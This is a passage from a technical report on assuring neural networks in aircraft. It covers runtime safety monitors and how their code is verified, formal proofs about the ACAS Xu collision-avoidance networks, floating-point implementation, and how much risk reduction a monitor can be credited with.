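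The time-of-day tests also defined success loosely, counting any run in which the aircraft stayed within 40 ft (12 m) of the centreline, eight times Boeing's limit. The paper by He and Schumann describes the rules and the analysis behind them, but it doesn't report how many failures the monitor caught or how often it raised false alarms. The study is good evidence that simulation can find useful limits, but it doesn't show how much safer the monitored aircraft is.

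### Who checks the monitor?

A monitor can fail because its code doesn't match its rule, or because the rule doesn't match what the engineers meant. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, deal with the code. Their tool, CopilotVerifier, examines each C program that Copilot generates and proves three things about it:

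- At the start, the program's memory holds the same values as the streams in the specification.
- If the memory and the streams match before a step, they also match after it, whatever the inputs.
- At each step, the program raises the same alarms as the specification, with the same data.

Together these guarantee that the program and its specification never diverge. The tool breaks the proof into small logical statements that an automatic solver can check. For a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures, it produces 5 statements about the start and 44 about the step.

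The tool exposed several bugs in Copilot itself. For example, the C code for the function that gives the sign of a number returned 1 for zero, but the specification required 0. Scott and colleagues also verified a monitor that detects when a drone gets too close to another aircraft, and monitors that NASA's Langley Research Center flew on drones. The Langley monitors warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a satellite signal.

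Scott and colleagues' proof still depends on Clang, the compiler that translates the C code for the computer. By default, their tool also doesn't calculate with decimal numbers. It shows that the program performs the same operations as the specification in the same order, so both could still have harmful rounding errors.

Torens and colleagues examined how an RTLola monitor for ADS-B data could meet DO-178C. The monitor needs the highest assurance level required of the function it protects. They treated the RTLola rules as the detailed requirements and the generated program as the source code. They gave each requirement an identifier, which the compiler copies into the code so that the code can be traced to its requirements, as required.

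They justify compliance with six of the sixteen DO-178C objectives they discuss by saying that automatic compilation ensures it. That holds only if the compiler is correct, and they leave its formal qualification to future work. Until then, they rely on reviews and tests, which the readable code is meant to make easier.

The paper's printed example shows that the reviews are needed. The specification calculates a bearing error as arctan(370.4 / (r − 370.4)), where r is the range in metres, but the generated code computes 370.4/r − arctan(370.4). At a range of 10 km, the specification gives 0.038 radians (2.2°) and the code gives −1.53 radians. The printed line of code may have been simplified for publication, but if it came from the compiler, a proof like CopilotVerifier's would have caught the mistake.

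Such a proof would not catch a mistake in the rule. The bearing rule, as printed, is true when the error exceeds its limit, and the alarm sounds when the rule is false. The alarm would then sound for small errors but not for large ones.

The heading rule went wrong in a subtler way. He and colleagues originally wrote it as

□((|he| > 10°) U[0,9 s] (|he| ≤ 8°))

where U means "until". This requires the heading error to stay above 10° until it falls to 8° or less. An error of 9° meets neither condition, so it breaks the rule at once, although the engineers wanted an alarm only after ten seconds at a larger angle. Running the rules on simulated drives with known outcomes would expose both mistakes quickly. Formal notation makes a rule precise, but engineers still have to test whether it is the rule they wanted.

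### Should the monitor have its own sensors?

Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, argue for keeping the safety function completely separate from the learned component. If a conventional safety function with its own simple sensors can prevent the accident, nobody has to show that the learned component is safe. They suggest that a car could stay in its lane by following a cable buried in the road, which takes only a few lines of ordinary code and would not be affected by shadows or dirty lenses. Nuclear reactors and railway signals already have separate protection of this kind.

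Under this arrangement, a bad learned component triggers the safety function too often, which makes the system less reliable but not less safe. The component could keep learning in service, because the safety argument doesn't depend on its behavior.

Jha and colleagues object that a monitor with simple sensors has much less information about the scene than the system it supervises. For example, if a self-driving car moves over to give a cyclist more room, a separate lane-keeping monitor that can't detect the cyclist may steer the car back towards the bicycle.

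Giving the monitor better perception creates a dilemma. If conventional software could interpret the scene well enough, the main system could use it instead of a neural network. If the monitor needs its own neural network, that network raises the same assurance problem and will probably get less development and testing than the main one.

Jha and colleagues prefer a monitor that shares the main system's model of the world, or builds a similar one from much the same sensors and software. Several kinds of sensor feed the model, which is continuously tested using its prediction errors. They find it plausible that different kinds of sensor fail independently, but they do not assume that different interpretations of the same sensor's data do. They still endorse separate monitors for last-second protection and for checking that the system is within its operational design domain.

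Their 2020 paper is purely conceptual, with no mathematics or case study. If the monitor shares the main system's model and perception misses a pedestrian, the monitor misses the pedestrian too. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this in their 2024 paper and conclude that a monitor relying on the main system's model can't provide strong assurance. A separate learned model adds little unless the system compares the two, because the monitor's model could be the wrong one.

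They recommend combining the approaches. Diverse perception systems contribute to a single model, a monitor checks planned actions against that model, and a simple conventional guard with its own sensors backs up both. The guard provides the assurance, while the learned layers keep its crude interventions rare enough to be tolerable.

The case for a separate monitor is strong when the task is keeping an aircraft on the pavement. Satellite and inertial sensors can measure the aircraft's position on a surveyed runway without interpreting an image, so the monitor loses little by ignoring the camera. Obstacles are harder, because a vehicle that has strayed onto the runway is not on any map. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a car whose main system recognises a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, while the simple guard detects only an obstruction and brakes hard. A guard on an aircraft would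 also have to brake or continue without identifying the obstruction, and the aircraft would have less room to stop.

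## What can be proved about a network before it flies?

The barriers described so far act during flight. Developers can also try to prove beforehand that a network never gives a dangerous answer for any input in a stated range, including inputs nobody thought to test. Such a proof requires an exact definition of a dangerous answer, which is much easier to write for collision avoidance than for camera images. Most of this research on aircraft has therefore used one family of collision-avoidance networks.

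### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu keeps drones away from other aircraft. Once a second it either reports that the drone is clear of conflict or advises a turn. The turn can be left or right, and weak (1.5° per second) or strong (3° per second), which makes five possible advisories. The choice depends on seven inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the drone's heading
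- the intruder's heading, relative to the drone's
- the drone's speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The original system uses a lookup table, not a neural network. Its designers modelled how each advisory changes the odds of a collision and calculated a score for every advisory in every situation. The drone looks up its situation in the table and takes the advisory with the best score. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen explain that the full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. A thinned version still has 120 million situations with five scores each, which takes up over 2 GB. They estimated that older certified avionics could handle less than 120 MB.

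A network trained to reproduce the scores needed only 2.4 MB, but it took fifty times as long as the table to give an answer. An array of 45 small networks replaced it, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. Only one network runs at a time, so the array is slightly faster than the table.

Small errors in the scores matter because the two best advisories often have similar scores. With an ordinary measure of training error, the large network reproduced the table's turning advisories only 72–74% of the time. Penalising errors more heavily when they could change the ranking raised this to 90–94%.

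In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had a near mid-air collision rate of 1.451 in 10,000, compared with 1.472 for the table. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, so on average the networks were about as safe as the table.

A network's average accuracy can hide local failures. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the published networks with the tables state by state. The networks matched the tables in 92–99% of the states where the correct advisory was "clear of conflict", but in only 57–70% of those that required a turn. Some mismatches are harmless, such as a strong left turn instead of a weak one, but simulation can't show that all of them are.

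### A proof with two neurons

The units in these networks are rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes max(0, z), which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ between 0 and 1 and x₂ between −1 and 1. These ranges form a box of possible inputs. The network has two ReLUs,

a = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

b = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

and its output is y = a + b. The property to prove is that y stays below 2.5 everywhere in the box.

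A verifier can start by propagating bounds. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −1 and 2, so a lies between 0 and 2. The same is true of b, so y lies between 0 and 4. This bound is correct but too loose, because it allows a and b to reach 2 together, which would require x₂ to be both 1 and −1.

Linear bounds keep track of the inputs that the units share. When z lies between −1 and 2, max(0, z) is never above the straight line 2(z + 1)/3. Using this line for both units gives

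y ≤ 2(x₁ + x₂ + 1)/3 + 2(x₁ − x₂ + 1)/3 = 4(x₁ + 1)/3

Because x₂ cancels out, y is at most 8/3, or about 2.67. This bound is much closer but still above 2.5, so the verifier splits the problem into cases by whether each unit is on (passing its input through) or off (giving zero).

| Case | Output | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| a off | b | 2 |
| a on, b off | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| a on, b on | 2x₁ | 2 |

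The three cases cover the whole box, so y never exceeds 2 and the property holds. If the limit had been 1.9, the verifier would have found a counterexample, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, where y is 2.

An ACAS Xu network of the kind used in verification research has 300 ReLUs, which allow up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations of on and off. Verifiers are practical only because they avoid checking most of these combinations separately. Within a small box of inputs, many ReLUs are always on or always off, and tight bounds rule out many of the remaining combinations.

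### From Reluplex to current verifiers

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues built a solver for this problem and tested it on the ACAS Xu networks. The solver extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear constraints. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, it treats each unit's input and output as separate variables and allows them to be inconsistent at first. It then fixes the inconsistencies one at a time and splits a unit into cases only when it has to.

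The 2017 tests covered ten properties. A typical property is that the system always gives an alert when an intruder is nearby. Some checks took seconds, others took days, and some never finished. Even so, the solver could handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods could.

The same properties are now a routine benchmark. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 186 ACAS Xu checks with a time limit of 116 seconds each. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with case splitting and runs on graphics processors. Engineers can run such checks themselves by following a packaged example from MathWorks, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

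The competition's networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, compared with about 13,000 for an ACAS Xu network. Network size alone is a poor guide to what verifiers can do, because checks on large image networks cover only tiny regions around individual images. *Conv-Reluplex* extends the 2017 method to convolutional networks, which are often used for images.

Verifiers can also be wrong. In the main part of the competition, three of the seven tools gave a total of 62 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. One tool, which samples inputs and does not guarantee its "safe" verdicts, accounted for 55 of them.

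A correct proof may still concern the wrong property. Boniol and colleagues checked the same ten properties on exact copies of the ACAS Xu tables, and four failed for at least one table. Each counterexample was a real violation in the original table. These failures don't necessarily contradict the earlier proofs, since researchers usually check six of the ten properties on only one network each. But where a table violates a property, engineers have to decide which of the two describes what the aircraft should do.

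### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Proofs about a network alone cover one advisory at a time, but avoiding a collision usually takes a sequence of advisories. Each turn changes the positions of the two aircraft, which changes the inputs for the next advisory. The aircraft can still collide even if every advisory satisfies its property, for example because a strong turn came a few seconds late.

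Closed-loop reachability analysis follows a whole set of encounters through time. For each one-second step, the verifier does three things:

1. It takes a box of possible encounters and finds every advisory that the network could give within that box.
2. For each of these advisories, it calculates where the two aircraft could be a second later.
3. It encloses the results in new boxes and starts again.

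If no box ever contains a collision, all the encounters in the starting set are safe. The method is similar to calculating recoverable sets, with the network in place of the recovery function. It takes a lot of computation because a box near the boundary between two advisories creates two branches. If this happened at every step, 20 seconds of flight would produce about a million branches. Each new box also includes some encounters that can't occur, so the analysis may report a collision that isn't possible. Smaller boxes reduce this problem, but the verifier then has to track more of them.

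*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) uses ACAS Xu as a test case for closed-loop analysis. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) works backwards from collisions and gives a counterexample in which the network fails to prevent one. The intruder approaches from almost directly behind, and the distance falls from about 4,200 ft to 1,800 ft in 11 seconds. No single advisory is obviously wrong, but the network advises a weak right turn until the intruder is about 2,300 ft away, and only then a strong one.

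The counterexample concerns an early prototype. Other researchers have proved that the networks avoid collisions in simplified versions of the system. Such proofs also depend on the model of the aircraft. For example, if the model assumes that the drone turns immediately, the proof does not cover a drone that responds two seconds late.

### Using the table where the proof fails

Instead of choosing a list of properties, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, take the table itself as the specification. Their hybrid design uses the network only where they can prove that it agrees acceptably with the table. They build it in four steps:

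1. They divide the space of inputs into boxes whose corners are entries in the table.
2. For each box, they list the advisories that the table gives at the corners.
3. They try to prove that the network gives only advisories from this list anywhere in the box.
4. If the proof fails, they store the table's entries for that box.

In 87% of the boxes the table has only one advisory, so the network must give that one. The rule is looser in the other boxes. If some corners have a weak left turn and others a strong one, the network may give either turn anywhere in the box, even right beside a corner where the table gives the other.

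DeepPoly, a fast tool based on bounds, settled the easier boxes in about 15 minutes. Reluplex and another exact solver then took 48 to 63 hours on the rest, mostly in the regions where the system advises a turn.

This work covered 304,000 boxes, in which only the distance and the two angles varied. The researchers fixed the speeds at 438 and 414 ft/s and assumed that the aircraft had already lost vertical separation. They considered these speeds usually the worst case, but the proof doesn't cover other speeds. Letting both speeds vary would give 121 times as many boxes, about 36.8 million. At the same rate, the exact solvers would need most of a year.

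In flight, a small program checks whether the current situation is in one of the stored boxes. If it is, the aircraft follows the table; otherwise it follows the network. The proof done before flight therefore defines the barrier, with the list of failed boxes as the monitor and the stored table entries as the recovery function.

This monitor has a large advantage over the perception monitors described earlier, which had to estimate whether an answer was wrong. Within the range of the proof, its residual hazard measured against the table is zero, and rejecting the network's answer does almost no harm because the table supplies another. The monitor gives no protection if the table is wrong. It also doesn't help if the intruder broadcasts a false position, because the network, the monitor and the table all use the same inputs.

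### Does the system still need a network?

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method that needs no solver. It tests networks for two open-source simplifications of the collision-avoidance system, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. It runs the networks on every entry in the tables and stores the correct advisory wherever a network is wrong. The networks were right on 99.65% of the entries for HCAS and 97.77% for VCAS.

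This guarantees the right advisory only at the table's grid points, so in flight the system rounds each situation to the nearest grid point before choosing an advisory. Rounding gives up a possible benefit of the network, which is smooth interpolation between grid points. Julian and colleagues found that their networks sometimes avoided a near-collision that the table did not, and they credited this interpolation.

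The hybrid also saves less memory than a comparison with ACAS X suggests. It takes 4.76 MiB for HCAS and 222.83 MiB for VCAS, which Christensen and colleagues compare with at least 4 GiB for a table-only ACAS X. But HCAS fixes both aircraft's speeds, so its own table is much smaller. Storing one byte per advisory would take about 2 MiB for HCAS's 2.2 million or so grid points and about 35 MiB for VCAS's 36.5 million, less than the hybrid takes in each case. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would reduce the VCAS hybrid to 20 MiB, but the same techniques could also shrink a plain list of advisories.

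Boniol and colleagues compressed the real ACAS Xu tables using binary decision diagrams instead of a network. These diagrams reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and merge branches that lead to the same answers. Each of the five tables shrank from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB and kept the same advisory in all of its nearly 90 million states.

| Design | Size | Guaranteed to match the table? | Keeps the scores? |
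|---|---|---|---|
| 45 networks (Julian and colleagues) | 2–3 MB | No | Approximately |
| Networks and stored boxes (Damour and colleagues) | About 122–218 MB | Acceptable advisories, at one pair of speeds | Approximately |
| HCAS networks and stored points (Christensen and colleagues) | 4.76 MiB | Yes, for a simplified table | No |
| Five decision diagrams (Boniol and colleagues) | 11.9 MB | Yes, at every grid point | No |

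ACAS Xu needs the scores when there are several intruders, because it combines each intruder's scores to choose one advisory. The decision diagrams can't support this because they store only the best advisory, and Boniol and colleagues expect that adding the scores would make the diagrams much larger. But for a single intruder, memory is no longer a good reason to use a network. The hybrid design is more useful for functions whose trusted version is too large to compress exactly.

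### From the verified model to the aircraft's computer

Verifiers often treat a network as a mathematical function of real numbers, but an aircraft's computer has to round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 100 million first and then adding 1 gives 1. A compiler or processor that changes the order of operations can therefore change a network's output. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same input could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another.

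The differences are usually tiny, but a tiny difference can change the advisory when two scores are almost equal. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, examine how to show that the code on the aircraft still does what the trained model did. They distinguish four levels of detail at which developers can describe a network:

- **Mathematics:** the functions and how they connect.
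- **Number format:** how many bits each number has, and what happens if a result doesn't fit.
- **Order of operations:** the sequence of every addition and multiplication, and the approximations used for functions such as exponentials.
- **Hardware:** the processor instructions, storage and rounding rules.

Matching all four levels makes the outputs identical to the last bit, but it is costly, and the training software changes often. Valot and colleagues instead calculate how much difference the requirements can tolerate. For the largest error, the rule is

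error of the aircraft's code ≤ error of the trained model + difference between the two

One test case is a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. Its largest error was 0.55 and the limit was 1.0, so the code could differ from the trained model by about 0.44 without breaking this requirement. Other requirements were stricter, and the strictest allowed a difference of 0.008. On an embedded processor, the largest difference in 4,288 samples was 0.0000007. A version with 16-bit floating-point numbers also passed, with a difference of 0.003, but one with 12-bit integers differed by 0.02 and failed.

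These are test results, and the researchers leave a proof of the maximum difference to future work. With such a proof, developers could show that a property proved for the model also holds for the code. In the two-neuron example, y is at most 2 and the limit is 2.5, so the property would hold for any code whose output always differs from the model's by less than 0.5.

A function with a finite table allows a more direct check. Boniol and colleagues ran their generated C code on every entry in the table and confirmed that it gave the right advisory. On one small embedded board, their code takes about 5 microseconds per state, so checking 90 million states would take about eight minutes.

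### Why camera images are harder

All these proofs start from a range of physical quantities and a rule that defines the correct output. Camera-based functions have no such rule, so a verifier has no complete property to prove. They also have no trusted table to use when the network is wrong.

Researchers can instead prove local robustness, which means that small changes to the pixels of an image the network interprets correctly don't change its answer. In one set of checks that Kaulen and colleagues describe, each pixel value can change by up to 1/255 of its full range. Another set tests a reduced version of the YOLO object detector on images of 52 by 52 pixels. The detector is robust on an image if, for every permitted change, at least one box still identifies the same object.

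Such proofs can rule out errors caused by adding slight sensor noise to the tested images. They don't cover the aircraft's own shadow, which darkens many pixels by far more than 1/255. Proofs about physical changes, such as camera movement, also cover only very small ones. One benchmark allows for camera movements on the order of 10 micrometres, a distance that an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s covers in about two millionths of a second. A proof of robustness also doesn't show that the network's original answer was right. If the network mistakes a taxiway for a runway, the proof shows only that it makes the same mistake on similar images.

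A generative model of the camera makes it possible to prove properties of the aircraft's behaviour. In the 2021 Cessna study, a network learned to draw the wing camera's view from the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error and two numbers that represent other variations in the scene. Joining this network to the steering network gives a single network whose input is these four numbers instead of an image. A verifier can then find every steering command possible for a range of positions, and a closed-loop analysis can check whether the aircraft stays on the runway. Kaulen and colleagues include a version of this combined network in the competition, where tools must prove that its output stays close to a simple linear formula.

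The proof covers only images that the generative model can generate. If the model was trained on images without the shadows and runway crossings that caused TaxiNet to fail, the verifier could miss both failures and still prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. Developers would need evidence that the model can generate every image the camera might record, and that range of images is about as hard to specify as a correct interpretation of the image.

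## How much risk reduction can a barrier be credited with?

In the collision-avoidance design that falls back on stored table entries, developers can prove that the barrier catches every network error within the proof's range. For most barriers, they can only estimate how many errors get through. Regulators compare such estimates with limits like 10⁻⁵ failures per flight hour for a major failure condition. The calculation is short, but one of its inputs is very hard to measure.

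### The arithmetic of one barrier

Suppose a learned component is dangerously wrong once in 1,000 flight hours, a rate of 10⁻³ per hour, and its monitor misses one error in 10,000. If the misses are unrelated to the causes of the errors, dangerous errors get through at a rate of

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per hour

Now suppose that 1% of the errors come from something that also blinds the monitor, such as dirt on a shared lens. The monitor misses all of these and one in 10,000 of the rest, so the rate becomes

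10⁻³ × (0.01 + 0.99 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

This is about a hundred times worse. Common-cause failures now make up 99% of the remaining risk, and a better monitor cannot reduce that risk below 10⁻⁵ per hour unless it also removes the shared cause.

Detecting an error doesn't help if the recovery function then fails. False alarms also carry a risk, because each one triggers a manoeuvre that the aircraft did not need. The full calculation is

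total rate = λ[c + (1 − c)m] + λ(1 − c)(1 − m)r + fh

Here λ is the component's rate of dangerous errors, c is the share of errors that also blind the monitor, and m is the share of the remaining errors that it misses. The recovery function fails with probability r. False alarms occur f times per hour, and each does harm with probability h. The table introduces these variables one at a time.

| What the calculation includes | Dangerous outcomes per hour |
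|---|---|
| No barrier | 10⁻³ |
| A monitor that misses one error in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% of errors also blind the monitor | 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ |
| One recovery in 1,000 fails | 1.11 × 10⁻⁵ |
| One false alarm per 100 hours, of which one in 1,000 does harm | 2.11 × 10⁻⁵ |

The finished barrier reduces the risk by a factor of about 47, not 10,000. A monitor that missed a tenth as many errors would lower the total risk by less than half a percent, while halving the false alarms would lower it by almost a quarter. At one false alarm per hour, the false alarms alone would be as dangerous as the component without a barrier.

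These figures are generous to the monitor. In the runway detection experiment, three monitors together still let through about half of the network's errors.

### Can anyone measure the overlap?

The floor on the combined failure rate depends on c, the share of the component's errors that also stop the monitor from detecting them. This component makes one dangerous error every 1,000 hours, so c could be at most one in a million for a combined rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. To show that with 99% confidence, developers would have to observe the monitor catching about 4.6 million independent errors without a miss. This would take 4.6 billion hours, the same time needed to show the 10⁻⁹ rate with equal confidence by testing the whole system.

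Developers can speed this up by deliberately causing errors, for instance by putting dirt on the lens. But they then choose which causes to test, so they will leave out any shared cause that nobody has thought of.

Software engineers met the same problem when they tried to make software safer by having separate teams write several versions of the same program. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* gives an example in which each version fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the versions failed independently, two would fail together at a rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. Even if the true rate were a thousand times higher, at 10⁻⁷, 100 years of testing would most likely show no joint failure. Experiments can therefore disprove independence when the overlap is large, but they can't confirm it at the level aircraft need.

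In the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of the inputs, and they failed together much more often than independence would predict. Those versions shared a specification. A network and a learned monitor often share training images as well, so there is little reason to expect their failures to overlap less.

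### What failure-free testing can show

Developers can avoid the question of overlap by testing the component and its barrier as one system. If that system fails at a constant rate λ, the chance that it gets through T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). To claim with 99% confidence that the rate is below λ, developers need a test so long that a system exactly at the limit would have only a 1% chance of passing:

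e^(−λT) = 0.01, so T = ln(100)/λ ≈ 4.6/λ

| Claimed limit per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One aircraft flying non-stop |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 4,600 | 6 months |
| 10⁻⁵ | 460,000 | 53 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 46 million | 5,300 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.6 billion | 525,000 years |

A single failure during the test raises the factor from 4.6 to 6.6. The hours must also be independent and typical of service, so a hundred hours of clear weather at one airport would not qualify. Retraining the network restarts the count because the old hours are evidence about the old weights.

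Engineers have tried to shorten testing by fixing each fault they find and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this method to test data from six programs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Extrapolation is even less suited to neural networks, because retraining can introduce new errors while removing old ones.

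Simulators can accumulate test hours much faster than any method available to Butler and Finelli. Ten thousand simulators, each running ten times faster than real time, would complete 4.6 billion hours in about five years. But the resulting claim would apply only to the simulated world. If TaxiNet's testers had left shadow rendering off from the start, they could have run any number of hours without finding the shadow problem. To support a claim of 10⁻⁹, the simulator would have to reproduce every dangerous condition that occurs more than about once in a billion hours, and nobody has a complete list of those conditions.

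### A certificate for one failure in a billion?

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that regulators choose an acceptable failure probability and developers then show by sampling that a network meets it. The developers take images that the network classifies correctly, make many slightly altered copies of each, and record the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy. They fit a normal distribution to these confidences and calculate how often one would cross a limit. Averaging over many images gives an estimated failure probability, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in the estimate.

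Levy and Perl state that for a limit of 10⁻⁹ and 99% confidence, the inequality lets developers calculate the required sample size in advance. That is true, but they don't give the answer. If α is the permitted chance of being wrong and ε is the margin of error, the sample size is

n ≥ ln(1/α) / (2ε²) = 4.6 / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

At a million images per second, this would take about 73,000 years. A test on independent images with no failures would support the same claim with 4.6 billion images, half a billion times fewer. Hoeffding's inequality requires so many images because it holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, including those that vary far more than the count of a rare failure. Its margin shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so even a trillion images without a failure would lower the bound only to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶.

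Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bound is "notoriously conservative" and may reject some networks that are safe enough. At 10⁻⁹, it would reject every such network, because developers could not collect a large enough sample.

The case study, on a car's emergency braking system, describes the steps but reports no measurements. It also compares a limit per operating hour with a probability per altered image. Because the sampling starts from correctly classified images, the calculation leaves out any pedestrian the network misses in the original image.

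Levy and Perl cite tests on small ACAS Xu networks as evidence of accuracy. The estimates in those tests were within 1% of the exact values. If this means one percentage point, as in their other comparison, the possible error is ten million times the target. Their proposal that regulators publish a number before anyone tests against it is good, and it doesn't depend on this method.

### From errors per image to failures per hour

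Developers usually measure a vision network by its errors per image, while safety limits apply per flight hour. For conventional software, Butler and Finelli convert one to the other by assuming a constant probability p of failure on each input. With K inputs per hour, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is

1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ Ktp

With ten inputs per second, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight would require p, the probability of failure on each input, to be 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. At the same input rate, a network that is wrong on one image in 1,000 would make 36 errors per hour.

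Neither figure predicts accidents well, because successive images show almost the same scene. If errors come in runs of about 50 images, 36 wrong images per hour amount to fewer than one episode per hour, but each lasts five seconds, which is long enough to steer an aircraft off its line.

Runs of errors make the hourly count look better, but they also weaken any rule that tolerates brief glitches. If errors were independent, the chance that three given images in a row were all wrong would be one in a billion. With runs of 50, each wrong image has about a 98% chance of being followed by another, so the chance is nearly one in 1,000 and the rule is almost useless.

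Many errors are harmless, such as a position estimate that is off by 20 cm or a missed sign while the aircraft is parked. Other outputs may be dangerous even though they don't count as errors, such as a small bias in the same direction on every image, which could pass an accuracy test and still push the aircraft steadily to one side.

A network's error rate depends on the mix of images it receives. A trained network always gives the same answer for the same image, so the only randomness is in which images arrive. Suppose a network is wrong on 20% of images taken at dawn and 0.1% of those taken at other times. If 1% of its images come from dawn flights, its overall error rate is 0.3%. If an airline's new schedule raises that share to 10%, the error rate rises to 2.1%, even though the network is the same.

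### Missed signs and an emergency brake

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through the conversion for an aircraft emergency braking system. A network detects "no entry" signs at an airport, and the system alerts the crew when the aircraft approaches one. It can also brake automatically, but the analysis covers only the alert. The pilot remains the main barrier, so losing the alert is a minor failure condition with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

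The conversion has four steps:

1. A fault tree, which traces how failures of parts combine into a failure of the system, allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. Because an average flight passes two signs, the limit is halved to 2 × 10⁻⁴ for each taxi operation.
2. The aircraft's speed and braking determine how many images the network has to work with, which is 12.
3. The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images. It therefore misses the sign if the network fails on 7 or more.
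4. The binomial formula gives the largest miss rate per image that keeps this probability below the limit.

The short time available for detection determines the number of images. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, and the network must detect the sign from no more than 85 m away. The aircraft travels 46 m while the pilot reacts and another 20 m while braking at 6 m/s². That leaves 19 m, or about 1.2 seconds, for detection.

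If p is the miss rate per image and images are independent, the probability of missing the sign is

P = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. This reaches the limit when p is about 12.4%, and Pai sets the requirement at 10%. At that rate the system misses about one sign in 20,000. A network that fails on every tenth image can apparently meet a limit of one missed sign in 5,000.

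Under this formula, making the limit a hundred times stricter would lower the permitted miss rate only from 12.4% to about 6%. The drop is this small only because the formula treats the 12 images as independent, which they are not.

A small change to the example removes most of it. If one sign in 100 stands in glare, where the network misses 60% of images, and the network misses 9.5% of images elsewhere, its average miss rate is still 10%, so it meets the requirement. But it now misses two-thirds of the signs in glare, or one sign in 150 overall, which is more than 30 times the limit.

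Pai recognises that the images are correlated. He says developers may assume independence when setting requirements but not when verifying them, so they must test the finished component with realistic image sequences. He also argues that random errors lie between perfect and worst-case behaviour, so the derived requirements are the minimum tolerable. The glare example shows why the 10% requirement is not enough on its own. Developers have to test the limit on missed signs directly, which at 99% confidence takes about 23,000 independent taxi operations without a miss. That many operations would be feasible in a test campaign, at least for a minor failure condition.

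He also uses Hoeffding's inequality, but with a margin of 1.2 percentage points, which requires 26,393 independent images. The inequality is practical at this scale, though not at 10⁻⁹.

The choice of formula also affects which miss rates are acceptable. An earlier study of the same braking system used a Poisson distribution, an approximation for rare events, and accepted a 19% miss rate per image with a threshold of 5 detections. Under the binomial formula, this combination misses about one sign in 2,500, twice the limit. Pai leaves false detections to later work, so the analysis does not yet show how often the system would alert the crew unnecessarily.

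### Sharing assurance levels between parts

Aviation guidelines avoid assigning failure probabilities to software. Designers instead claim credit for a barrier through development assurance levels. The usual guideline for aircraft systems, ARP4754A, lets them develop some parts less rigorously if other parts provide protection.

In the classic arrangement for a level A function, the monitor and the backup are both level A, and the complex function is level C. Fenn and colleagues note that when a conventional system has only a main function and a backup, the guideline allows the main function to be level A and the backup level C. With a learned main function, the levels would have to be reversed, because the backup is the part that developers know how to assure.

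Fenn and colleagues list three conditions that current processes attach to the reduction:

- The learned function must still reach at least level C, and designers may take this credit only once in the design.
- The monitor must correctly detect every failure condition of the learned function under all operating conditions.
- No failure condition of the learned function may cause the monitor to fail.

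The rule that credit can be taken only once prevents designers from stacking reductions. For example, if they have already lowered camera-based steering to level C because an independent satellite-based system backs it up, they can't use a monitor to justify lowering the network's level again.

Even level C is a problem to reach, because it still requires traceability, which a network's weights lack. Fenn and colleagues found no agreed way to demonstrate what assurance a learned function has achieved. ARP6983, an industry standard for learned components, also limits the level they may have.

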